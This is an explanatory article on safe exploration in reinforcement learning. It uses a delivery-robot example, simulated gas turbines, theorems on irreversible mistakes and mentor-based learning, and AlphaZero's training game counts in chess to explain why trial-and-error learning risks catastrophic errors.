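# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: why trial and error runs into dangerous mistakes, and how they are prevented

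## The safe exploration problem and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher later. Engineers have used the method for board games, robots, cooling data centres and fine-tuning language models. The agent finds out which actions are right by trying them, so nobody has to tell it. This creates a safety problem, because some actions do serious damage the first time an agent tries them. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions without causing unacceptable harm, both during and after training.

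### A delivery robot and a staircase

Take a wheeled robot that carries parcels from an office mail room to desks on the same floor. The corridor runs straight towards an open staircase, and the robot has to turn left just before the top step. The robot's state at any moment is its position, its speed and whether it holds a parcel. Every second it takes one of four actions (drive forward, turn left, turn right or brake), and the designer's software then issues a reward, a single number such as +10 for a delivered parcel or −0.1 for each second on the way. An episode is one complete run of the task, which starts in the mail room and ends when the robot reaches the desk or something else stops the trip.

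The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues write it as the tuple (S, A, P, r, γ) in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2026). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
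| S | The set of states | Every combination of position, speed and load |
| A | The set of actions | Forward, left, right, brake |
| P | The probability of each next state, given a state and an action | Braking on a dry floor nearly always stops the robot; on a wet floor it sometimes skids |
| r | The reward | +10 for a delivery, −0.1 per second |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less | With γ = 0.99, a delivery 50 seconds away counts for about 6 points, not 10 |

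A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The value of a state s is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π: V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. Training is a search for the policy with the highest value. The robot starts without knowing P, so it has to estimate values from its own trips.

### Exploration and exploitation

Early in training those estimates are poor. At each step, the robot can exploit, by taking the action its current estimates rank highest, or explore, by taking another action to improve the estimates. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the top-ranked action greedy. A robot that always took the greedy action could settle on the first tolerable route it found, however roundabout.

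The simplest way to mix the two is ε-greedy exploration, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as well known but simplistic. The robot picks an action at random with probability ε, a small number such as 0.1, and otherwise takes the greedy action. Suppose the robot is in front of the staircase and its greedy action is already the correct left turn. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, it still drives forward with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 on each trip, and the chance of at least one fall passes one half on the 28th trip. Cutting ε to 0.01 only postpones that point to the 277th trip. A fall doesn't make another one less likely, because the random pick ignores the robot's estimates.

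Other methods direct exploration instead of choosing actions at random. One of them, R-max, adds a bonus to any step whose outcome the agent does not yet know well. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the size of that bonus as the largest reward available in the task. The robot has never been on the stairs, so the stairs carry the full bonus and the robot heads for them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) observes that neither ε-greedy nor R-max makes any attempt to avoid danger. It adds that a strategy that follows one exploratory plan for a long time could do more harm than random actions.

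Turning off exploration prevents an agent from finding better behavior. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) describes a robot that travels near a cliff and explores by adding random noise to routes already known to be safe. With no noise, the robot never goes over the edge, but it also never finds a better route. Increasing the noise leads to more discoveries but raises the chance of damage.

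### Three demands that go by the name "safe"

A violation is a single instance of entering a state or taking an action that the designer has ruled out. For the robot, going down the stairs is a violation. "Safe reinforcement learning" can mean any of three things, and a method that achieves one can fail badly at the others.

They may want only the final policy to be safe. The trained robot must keep off the stairs, but it doesn't matter how many robots are wrecked during training. This is sensible when the wrecks happen in a simulator. The helicopter-hovering event of the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition worked this way. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), the organisers scored performance after the learning phase.

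Researchers may want few violations during training. In their earlier paper, García and Fernández tried to train agents on four tasks while limiting car crashes, toppled poles, helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies. Fraunhofer's *Machine Learning*, an explainer from the German research organisation, also distinguishes learning a safe policy from preventing unsafe actions while the agent is still learning.

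Designers may instead want no violations at all. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) sets this goal for data-centre cooling units and robots, "where critical constraints must never be violated". Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, because exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware.

The three can differ in practice. A robot can finish training with a perfect policy after two hundred falls. Another can finish training without a fall because it hardly left the mail room, then fall down the stairs on its first real delivery. The difference between "few" and "none" is also larger than it looks. The constrained Markov decision process, now the most common formal model in the field, usually limits an expected total, and a limit of one fall per thousand trips on average allows about ten falls in ten thousand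 trips.

Probably no one can guarantee literally zero falls. Moldovan and Abbeel argued that in most environments there is always a very small chance that an unlucky run of events will break the system, so they asked for safety with a probability that the user chooses. Any guarantee of zero falls depends on its assumptions about floors, brakes and sensors being correct.

The literature uses more than one of these meanings. García and Fernández's survey defines safe reinforcement learning as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", and the "and/or" includes methods that protect only the finished system. Kushwaha and colleagues write "during training and deployment", which is stricter. The constraint itself can also be expressed in different ways, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews seven common ones.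 Readers therefore learn little from a claim that an algorithm is "safe" unless they know which requirement it meets.

### Poor actions and catastrophic ones

A wrong turn loses the robot ten seconds, or one point of reward. The designer can tolerate many such poor actions because each one improves the robot's estimates. But the designer will not accept even one fall down the stairs, however much the robot would learn from it, because the fall may destroy the robot or injure somebody below. Amodei and colleagues contrast Atari games, where the worst outcome is some lost score, with the real world, where a bad action can destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave.

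Ordinary reward does not capture this difference, because value is an average. Suppose the designer scores a fall at −100. A shortcut with a one-in-a-thousand risk of falling then lowers the expected reward by 0.1 points, the same as one second of delay, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take the shortcut if it saves two seconds.

One remedy is to separate the two kinds of outcome mathematically. Following earlier work by Geibel and Wysotzki, García and Fernández (2012) define a set of error states, in which the episode ends with damage to the agent or to something else. The risk of a state under a policy is the probability that an episode starting there ends in an error state. This risk is 1 if the agent is already in an error state and 0 if the episode has ended without damage. For any other state, it lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the policy.

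*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) defines terms for both the damage and the moments before it. A transition is fatal if its reward falls below a chosen threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. The robot at rest before the top step is in a critical state, since braking or turning will save it. If it rolls towards the step too fast for its brakes, it is in a supercritical state, although nothing bad has happened yet and its reward is still the usual −0.1.

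Hans and colleagues tested their ideas on a small simulation of a gas turbine whose equations contain the same trap. The state consists of the fuel level f and the combustion chamber's "humming" h, which can damage the machine. At each step the agent can raise or lower f by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. The humming then becomes the larger of 2fh and f/5, so it grows whenever f is above one half. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and any reward below −1 counts as fatal.

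If the agent starts at f = 0.5 and h = 0.1 and raises the fuel step by step, the humming is about 0.98 at f = 0.85, and the agent can still recover. One step later, at f = 0.90, the humming is 1.76 and the reward is about 3.1, well above the average of 1.166 that the optimal policy earns. But it is already too late to save the turbine. Even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming reaches 10 within four steps and the reward drops to about −2. An agent that judged danger by its latest reward would miss this, because its reward is the highest so far just as the failure becomes unavoidable.

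### How the problem got its name

Hans and colleagues at Siemens wrote that their paper would "define and address the problem of safe exploration". Researchers had studied risk in reinforcement learning since the 1990s, but Hans and colleagues objected that earlier methods either assumed a known system or tolerated undesirable states during exploration. They proposed a safety function, which estimates how bad things could get after a given action, and a backup policy (more generally, a fallback policy), which returns the system to familiar states. In two experiments on the simulated turbine, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition and collected enough data to find a policy as good as the optimum. The turbine had only two state variables and no randomness, and the paper left larger and noisier systems as open questions.

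Four years later, Moldovan and Abbeel found a reason why the field had paid so little attention. Most exploration methods came with strong guarantees, but nearly all of these assumed that the agent can eventually get from any state back to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. This was presented as a harmless technicality, but it is false for a helicopter that can crash. Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety in terms of the ability to return, and noted that human learners preserve this ability without being told to. A novice pilot of a model helicopter, for example, lifts it barely off the ground and sets it down again several times before trying anything else.

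In a 2015 survey, García and Fernández sorted the existing methods into two families. Some change what the agent maximises, for example by optimising the worst case instead of the average. Others keep the objective but change how the agent explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. They also state that in high-risk environments an agent cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without some knowledge from outside its own experience.

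In 2016, Amodei and colleagues brought safe exploration to a wider audience as one of five practical problems of accidents in machine learning. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. They granted that designers often get by with a hard-coded rule, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works if only a few things can go wrong and the designer knows them all in advance, which is unlikely for a power grid. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, published the same year, noted that most learning algorithms still let robots make unsafe decisions as they explore.

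### Five decisions for the designer

The designer of the delivery robot first has to decide where the trials happen. A fall down a simulated staircase does no damage, but Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture every complex situation. The designer then has to set the limits, which could be a penalty in the reward, a cap on the number of falls, or a ban on entering the last two metres before the top step.

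The designer must also decide what enforces a written limit. The training algorithm may do so, or a separate component may override the robot's choice, as the hard-coded climb does for the helicopter. Either way, someone has to know that stairs are dangerous. The designer can supply that knowledge directly, or choose to get it from recorded expert trips or from a supervisor who watches the robot at work. Supervision is difficult because, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, the agent may explore too often or too fast for a human to judge each action.

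The last decision is how to check the result, which depends on what the designer required. Testing the finished robot is enough if the requirement was a safe final policy, but if it was few or no falls during training, someone has to count the falls from the first episode.

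## Why trial and error runs into the errors it should avoid

Suppose the delivery robot comes to two unmarked doors in a part of the building where it has never been. One opens onto a lift that would cut a minute off every later trip, and the other onto the bare edge of a loading dock. The robot has no data on either door, so its estimates for them are equal. It may drive off the dock if it tries one, but if it tries neither, every later trip will take a minute longer than it could.

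*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. A better algorithm would not help. If two buildings differ only in which door hides the dock, the robot's observations are identical in both until it opens a door. So if it has to choose, it picks the left door with the same probability p in both buildings. It therefore drives off the dock with probability p in one building and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of these probabilities is a half or more.

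An agent that learns only from outcomes has no data about an action until it takes it, so it cannot tell beforehand whether the action is catastrophic or harmless. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call the problem "hopeless" for such an agent.

The argument has two premises: an agent can learn only from outcomes, and some mistakes are permanent. Nearly all of learning theory, like the exploration methods that Moldovan and Abbeel criticised, drops the second premise and assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Theorists usually judge an algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy, such as the best one available. They want regret to be sublinear, growing more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. An algorithm can meet that standard by trying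 every behaviour, provided later gains can make up for any early loss.

Accidents happen for several reasons, even though most robots have more experience than the one at the two doors and may be replaceable.

### Random actions continue after the robot has learned the right one

The robot could also face a ledge that takes 20 steps to cross, where one of its four actions at every step would drive it over the edge. Even if its greedy action is already correct everywhere, with ε = 0.1 it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step, the same risk as at the staircase. It survives all 20 steps with probability 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60, so it falls in about 40% of episodes. With ε = 0.01, it still falls in about 5% of them.

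Designers often shrink ε as training goes on. Suppose ε is 1 in the first episode, ½ in the second and 1/k in the kth, and a new robot replaces each wrecked one. About 40 robots then fall in the first 10,000 episodes, and every further tenfold increase in episodes adds 11 or 12 more. The total grows without limit because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. Shrinking ε faster, for example as 1/k², keeps the total finite, but the robot may then stop exploring before it has found the good routes.

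The learning rule also affects how often an agent makes dangerous mistakes. In a standard exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses one point per step, and if it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The algorithm Q-learning estimates the value of each action as if the agent will always choose the action it rates highest from then on. It learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge, and random actions sometimes take the agent over. A related algorithm, Sarsa, estimates values for the actions the agent actually takes, including the random ones, and learns a longer route further from the cliff. Sarsa reduces later falls, but it still learns about the cliff by falling off it. A neural network can also lose such a lesson in later training, as happened to an agent playing the video game Pong.

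### Rare accidents are missing from the data

The robot now has a shortcut over a polished floor, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of skidding down the stairs on each crossing. The chance of 500 crossings without an accident is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. If no accident happens, the robot's estimate of the risk, accidents divided by crossings, is zero. A larger penalty for falling would not change what the robot learned from those crossings, because it never received the penalty.

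More data improve the robot's estimate of how often it falls, but collecting them leads to more falls. If it falls on average once per 1,000 crossings, it needs 2,995 crossings for a 95% chance of at least one fall. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, it needs roughly 25 falls, because the relative error of a count is about one over the square root of the count. That would take about 25,000 crossings.

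A cautious designer could replace the estimate of zero with an upper limit on the accident rate. After 500 clean crossings, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.6%, six times the true rate. But a floor with no danger would give the same clean record and the same limit, so a designer using this limit must either ban both floors or allow both.

### The fatal choice can come long before the harm

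In the gas turbine that Hans and colleagues simulated, the reward was highest just as failure became unavoidable. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) call this kind of trap a "dead-end" in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. A state is a dead-end if every path from it reaches a bad final state, with probability 1, after some finite number of steps. They assume that the agent receives a signal when it enters the bad final state, but not when it enters the dead-end, which may happen far earlier.

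*LifeGate*, a toy problem in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), adds a random delay between a mistake and its consequence. Once the agent enters the dead-end region of a grid, it drifts towards a "death gate" whatever it does. At each step it moves one square closer with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays put. From five squares away, it takes about seven steps on average to reach the gate, and about one run in ten takes ten steps or more. The agent therefore can't find its mistake by counting back a fixed number of steps from the end.

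Delay also means that the robot has more accidents before it learns. Suppose a wrong turn sends it into a skid through three states, and it then falls whichever of its four actions it takes in each state. Basic Q-learning updates the value of an action from the immediate reward and the best estimate in the next state, so a state looks bad only after all four of its actions have low values. The robot needs at least four falls to lower the values in the last state of the skid, four more for the middle state and four more for the first. The value of the wrong turn itself drops at the thirteenth fall at the earliest. Algorithms that pass the final score back to every step of the trip can lower it after one fall, but they also lower the values of the harmless actions on that trip.

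That side effect can keep an agent from learning something useful. In Pommerman, a game in which players lay bombs in a maze, a bomb takes nine steps to explode. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calculates that an agent with five possible moves at each step can follow 5⁹ = 1,953,125 paths before the explosion, and that in the most extreme positions only one of them is safe. For an agent that moves at random, laying bombs therefore correlates strongly with losing, even though the random steps afterwards cause the losses. This correlation may delay or prevent the agent from learning to use bombs, which it needs to do well.

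An agent can still escape some catastrophes by changing course just before they happen. *Trial without Error* (2017) calls these "locally avoidable". In its version of Pong, the agent must keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and moving up at the last moment is enough. Other accidents have causes that are harder to locate. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the example of a car crash, where it may be unclear which action, in which state, was the root cause. The paper avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent can identify catastrophic mistakes as they occur, which does not hold for dead-ends.

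### A permanent error ends the learning

If an owner has only one robot and a fall destroys it, no robot is left to use what could be learned from the fall. Any robot still running has never had a fatal accident, so the absence of one from its history doesn't show whether it was careful or lucky.

A low average risk per step can hide this danger. Suppose a robot's risk of a fatal error is ½ on the first step, ⅓ on the second and 1/(t + 1) on step t. The average risk per step shrinks to zero, so the robot seems to be learning well. But its chance of surviving T steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × T/(T + 1), which equals 1/(T + 1). After 999 steps, the average risk per step is about 0.65%, and the chance that the robot is still running is 1 in 1,000.

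Plaut and colleagues' 2024 model replaces the usual sum of rewards with a product. Each factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on one step, so the product is the chance of avoiding it altogether. Sublinear regret is too weak a target because it allows any number of harmful mistakes if they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues instead require total regret to approach zero, so that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches that of the reference policy.

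### When the known safe actions reveal nothing about the others

Sridharan and Yoo (2024) prove in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* that forbidding every action the agent has not yet shown to be safe can cause a fixed loss in every round.

In each of T rounds, their learner picks an action a, incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and gets a noisy reading of a constraint value f\*(a). The action is safe if f\*(a) ≤ 0. The learner does not know f\*, but it has a collection of candidate functions that includes f\*, and a starting set of actions that are safe under every candidate. With high probability, it must satisfy the constraint in every round. Their proposition concerns a set of actions P\* with three properties:

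- Every action in P\* is safe.
- Even exact knowledge of f\* throughout P\* cannot certify any action outside it. For each outside action, at least one candidate agrees with f\* on P\* but makes that action unsafe.
- The best action in P\* has a loss at least c\* higher than the best safe action overall.

Under these conditions, any learner that keeps to the constraint in every round has regret of at least c\*T. Sridharan and Yoo prove this by giving the learner all of P\* as its starting set, which can only help it. Even if the learner measures every action in P\* perfectly, each action outside P\* might still be unsafe, so the learner has to stay inside and add at least c\* to its regret every round. If c\* = 0.2, its regret after 10,000 rounds is at least 2,000.

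In one example, the only action known to be safe is the zero vector, and every action a must satisfy f·a ≤ 0, where the direction f is unknown. This is like a robot on a platform with an edge somewhere in direction f, and a sensor that reads f·a, the rate at which a move a carries the robot towards the edge. While the robot stands still, the sensor's true reading is zero wherever the edge is, so the robot learns nothing about the edge's direction. Any move might be towards the edge, so the robot has to stand still forever.

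The result changes if the robot starts with some moves known to be safe. Suppose the constraint is f·a ≤ b, and the designer guarantees that every move of length up to b is safe. The robot can then make small moves, read the sensor and rule out candidates for f. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm has regret of at most order (d/b)√T, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions. The average loss therefore shrinks to zero as T grows, although halving b doubles the bound.

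The proposition also depends on allowing no violations at all. If the constraint only has to hold on average over many rounds, the learner can try actions that might be safe, then correct itself later if they are not. Sridharan and Yoo show that this removes much of the difficulty.

Their model has no states, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work. Shi, Liang and Shroff (*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, 2023) had already considered tasks with states, in which a safe action now can force an unsafe state later. Their algorithm must be given a safe way through the task, since otherwise the agent cannot avoid unsafe states in its first episode. It must also be given a list of the states each action can lead to, though not their probabilities. The agent may permanently avoid the best action if the list includes a danger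 that never occurs, and it will run into a real danger if the list omits it.

### Agents that never stop exploring

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examine agents that explore enough to be certain of eventually finding the best behaviour. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, the gap between its policy's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1.

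This standard is lenient because "best achievable" means the best the agent can achieve from its present situation. A robot at the bottom of the loading dock meets it, since no policy could do better from there. The danger comes from what the agent has to do to meet the standard everywhere.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, which they call the No Heaven Assumption. They then prove that any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent has no more recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. An autopilot that lost this ability would be severely limited in what it could do, which is why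 they use the word "incapacitated". They note that the word does not fit a chess program, which cannot destroy itself by any move.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the robot has driven along the dock's edge n times and survived. Imagine a world identical to the real one so far, in which the next drive along the edge brings maximum reward forever.
2. The robot's observations do not rule out this world. If the robot never drove along the edge again, it would stay short of the best achievable value there, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
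3. The same reasoning applies after every further drive. As long as opportunities keep arising, the robot must therefore take them infinitely often.
4. If each drive destroys the robot with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n drives is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero. With ε = 0.001, it is below 1% after 5,000 drives.

The No Heaven Assumption matters at the second step because, if the robot already had near-maximal reward, the imagined world could not be better. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that become optimal only on average over time. They add that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time behaves this way even without the No Heaven Assumption.

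The theorem does not cover agents that may settle for less than the best policy. A Bayesian agent starts with probabilities for the possible environments, updates them and maximises expected reward. It may stop exploring when it expects further exploration to yield less reward. In Cohen and colleagues' example, action 0 always gives a reward of ½, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of ¼ to action 1 giving a reward of 1 from the first step, and ½ to it never doing so. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 immediately has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that it never gives one rises to 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

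Stopping protects the agent from the risks of further experiments, but the agent will miss the better reward if action 1 starts to produce it at step 200. One of the three authors accepted a similar loss as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough but never tried it.

### What weakens the argument

Both proofs depend on possibilities that the agent cannot rule out, such as that the platform's edge lies in another direction or that the next dangerous drive will turn out well. Any knowledge that rules out such possibilities weakens the argument.

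A robot can use a model of how the world works to predict a dangerous mistake without making it. A robot moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, and it can measure its deceleration in an ordinary corridor, far from any stairs. If that is 1 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs about 1.1 metres, so it can calculate that braking one metre from the top step is too late. But on a wet floor that halves the deceleration, it needs 2.25 metres, and if it brakes at the distance calculated from the dry corridor, it will go down the stairs.

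Similarity between states also helps an agent explore safely. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) presents an algorithm that applies what it learns about one state-action pair to similar pairs. It explores with a safety guarantee even though transitions are random and their probabilities are unknown. A common way to express similarity is a Lipschitz condition, |r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖, which limits how much the reward r can change per unit of distance.

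Stairs are a hard case for this condition. If the outcome changes from +10 to −100 within one centimetre, L must be at least 11,000 per metre, so from a point worth +10 the robot can be sure of a non-negative outcome only within 0.9 millimetres. A different measure of distance may work better. Plaut and colleagues allow any numerical description of the agent's situation, not only its position. It could include the reading of a downward-facing depth sensor, so that the edge of one staircase would resemble the edge of another.

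Data from earlier robots can reveal rare accidents. If ten robots have each crossed the polished floor 500 times, the chance that their combined records contain no falls is only 0.7%, compared with 61% for one robot. But the combined records contain five falls on average, so the data that helps an eleventh robot avoid falling comes from accidents other robots had. The records also contain no information about places none of the ten robots visited, such as a loading dock.

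### Assumptions that let an agent learn without a catastrophe

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) sorts theoretical work on safe exploration by the assumption it uses to avoid the Heaven or Hell problem. The table adds the paper's own assumption in the last row and shows what each one means for the delivery robot.

| Assumption | How it helps | Where it can fail for the robot |
|---|---|---|
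| Every mistake is recoverable, because losses are limited and the agent can reset or get back from any state | The agent can try everything and make up the loss later | A fall destroys the only robot |
| The agent knows the exact safety constraint | It never needs to test a forbidden action | The building plan omits a loading dock |
| The agent has a safe fallback with a known margin, and no single violation exceeds a known size | It can explore with a limited probability and use the fallback otherwise | A fall may injure someone, with no agreed limit on the damage |
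| A mentor can help | The agent sees the right action without having to try others | Nobody is on duty at night |
| Doing nothing is safe, and similar situations have similar outcomes | The agent acts only where a mistake would have a limited cost | Outcomes change abruptly at the top step |

As an example of the fallback row, suppose the designer allows an expected damage of 1 unit per trip, the fallback causes 0.6 units, and no action can cause more than 10. The robot can then take an untested action on about 4% of trips and use the fallback on the rest, because 0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 0.6 is just under 1. If the possible damage has no upper limit, taking untested actions on any percentage of trips could push the expected damage above 1 unit.

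Access to a mentor is not enough either, because the agent has to know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove that, in general, an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even if the mentor can always avoid catastrophe and similar inputs call for similar actions. They do obtain a safety guarantee when the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic.

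The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to high reward in environments with traps and no resets. Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, but the regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a state. Over a million steps, and ignoring constants, the bound works out to an average loss of about 0.10 per step with two features and 0.53 with ten.

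Liaw and Plaut study what an agent can achieve without a mentor. In each round, the agent sees an input x and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well at a familiar point, x = 0, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. If inputs are spread so widely that their average distance from 0 is infinite, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

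No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if every input lies at distance T. Committing once could lose LT − 1, while abstaining in all T rounds could give up a reward of 1 in each.

For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm achieves sublinear regret. It sets a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar point and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small boxes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. The agent still makes mistakes inside the region, but the similarity assumption limits their size. Over 10,000 rounds the radius is about 9.2, so with L = 1 a single attempt can lose only slightly more than 9.2. However, the designer has to set L in advance. If they set it to 1 when the true value is 100, one attempt near the edge of the region could lose about 920.

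## How many trials learning takes in chess, and where trials can be made harmless

An agent that needs more trials has more chances to cause an accident. Chess is a useful example because researchers have published how many games a program took to go from random moves to beating the strongest opponents available.

### AlphaZero's 44 million games

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind. It learned by self-play, choosing the moves for both sides of every game. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's parameters start out random, so its first estimates are worthless.

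A training game runs as follows:

1. Before each move, the program simulates 800 continuations from the current position. It favours moves that it has simulated rarely, that the network rates as probable, or that have led to promising positions.
2. It picks a move in proportion to how often the simulations chose it. A move that began 400 of the 800 continuations has a one-half chance. Some added noise makes the program try moves that it would otherwise neglect.
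3. At the end of the game, the rules of chess give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network, and the next games use the new version.

The adjustment reduces (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖². The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the proportions π from the search, and the third penalizes large values of the parameters θ.

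Training in chess took about 9 hours and 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and another 16 to train the network. DeepMind (2018) compares the speed of one game-playing chip to that of a graphics card anyone could buy.

The figure of 44 million chess games comes from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the preprint of the same work. The preprint lists 64 training chips instead of the published version's 16, but Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, compared the training statistics in both versions and found the chess figures unchanged.

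AlphaZero averaged about 1,360 games a second in training. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after 4 hours, or roughly 19 million games if it played at a steady pace. In the final match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6.

A human master plays far fewer games than AlphaZero. Decision Science News made a deliberately high estimate for someone who becomes a grandmaster before the age of 15, assuming 100 games a day for ten years, or 365,000 games. AlphaZero's total is about 120 times that. The comparison slightly overstates the human's advantage, since a young player also learns from teachers and books, and no human grandmaster plays as well as Stockfish.

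### Why published counts differ

Chess papers give different figures for how many games a program needs. In *Oracle-Guided Soft Shielding for Safe Move Prediction in Chess*, Rajendran, Arnez and colleagues (2026) write that reinforcement learning for chess requires "hundreds of thousands of episodes". AlphaZero played at least 40 times as many games, but this doesn't contradict their figure, because they don't tie it to a particular program or playing strength.

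The number of trials depends on how well the program has to play and what it starts with. KnightCap, an earlier program described in the 2017 preprint, started with piece values set by its programmers and reached human master level after training against a strong computer opponent. AlphaZero had to learn from its own results that losing a queen is worse than losing a pawn, and then become good enough to beat Stockfish.

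A small network may stop improving early because it cannot represent the finer differences between positions, while a larger one can keep improving with more games. Rajendran and colleagues' move predictor has only two convolutional layers, which pick out patterns on the board.

Because AlphaZero searches before each move, a game of 80 moves (counting both sides) involves 64,000 simulations. Over 44 million games, that comes to about 2.8 trillion simulations. A program that plays without search does much less computation per game, but it also gets less information from each game.

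DeepMind chose to generate 44 million games, which is not the smallest number that would have worked. For the board game Go, Yamashita found that the reported number of games rose from 21 million in the preprint to 140 million in the 2018 version, although both list 700,000 training steps. He asked whether this was a typing error. If it wasn't, the same algorithm can take the same number of training steps with nearly seven times as many games.

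### Why chess takes so many games

A game of 80 moves has only one result, so a loss caused by one blunder also counts against the loser's 39 good moves, just as a fall counted against the harmless actions on the robot's trip. The network can tell the bad move from the good ones only by comparing many games.

Detecting a small difference between two moves takes especially many trials. Suppose one opening move wins 50% of games and another wins 51%, ignoring draws. After n games with each move, the standard error of the difference between the measured win rates is √(0.5/n). For the true difference of one percentage point to be twice that error, n has to be 20,000, so the comparison takes 40,000 games.

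AlphaZero's search reduces the problem. It gives the network a target for every move as well as one for the whole game, and when a simulated line reaches checkmate, the search uses the rules to score it immediately. The search can therefore detect a blunder that allows checkmate two moves later before the program plays it. A mistake whose effects appear 30 moves later is much harder to find.

The opponent also changes during training. An attack that beats the network after one hour may fail against the network after four, so early results can overstate how good the attack is. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, generated its games with the best version so far and replaced it only when a new version beat it in 55% of their games. AlphaZero has no such test and always plays with its latest parameters. Some of its games are therefore spent correcting estimates that were right against earlier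 versions of the network.

### Learning from fewer trials

Sample efficiency measures how little experience an algorithm needs to reach a given level of skill. Two papers from 2026 describe methods that need much less experience because they start from an existing policy or from expert records instead of random behaviour.

Rajendran and colleagues trained their move predictor on 10,000 games that ended in checkmate, taken from the online chess site Lichess. The predictor then played 5,000 games against Stockfish, and they retrained it on those. The combined 15,000 games are about one three-thousandth of AlphaZero's total, but the resulting player is much weaker than AlphaZero.

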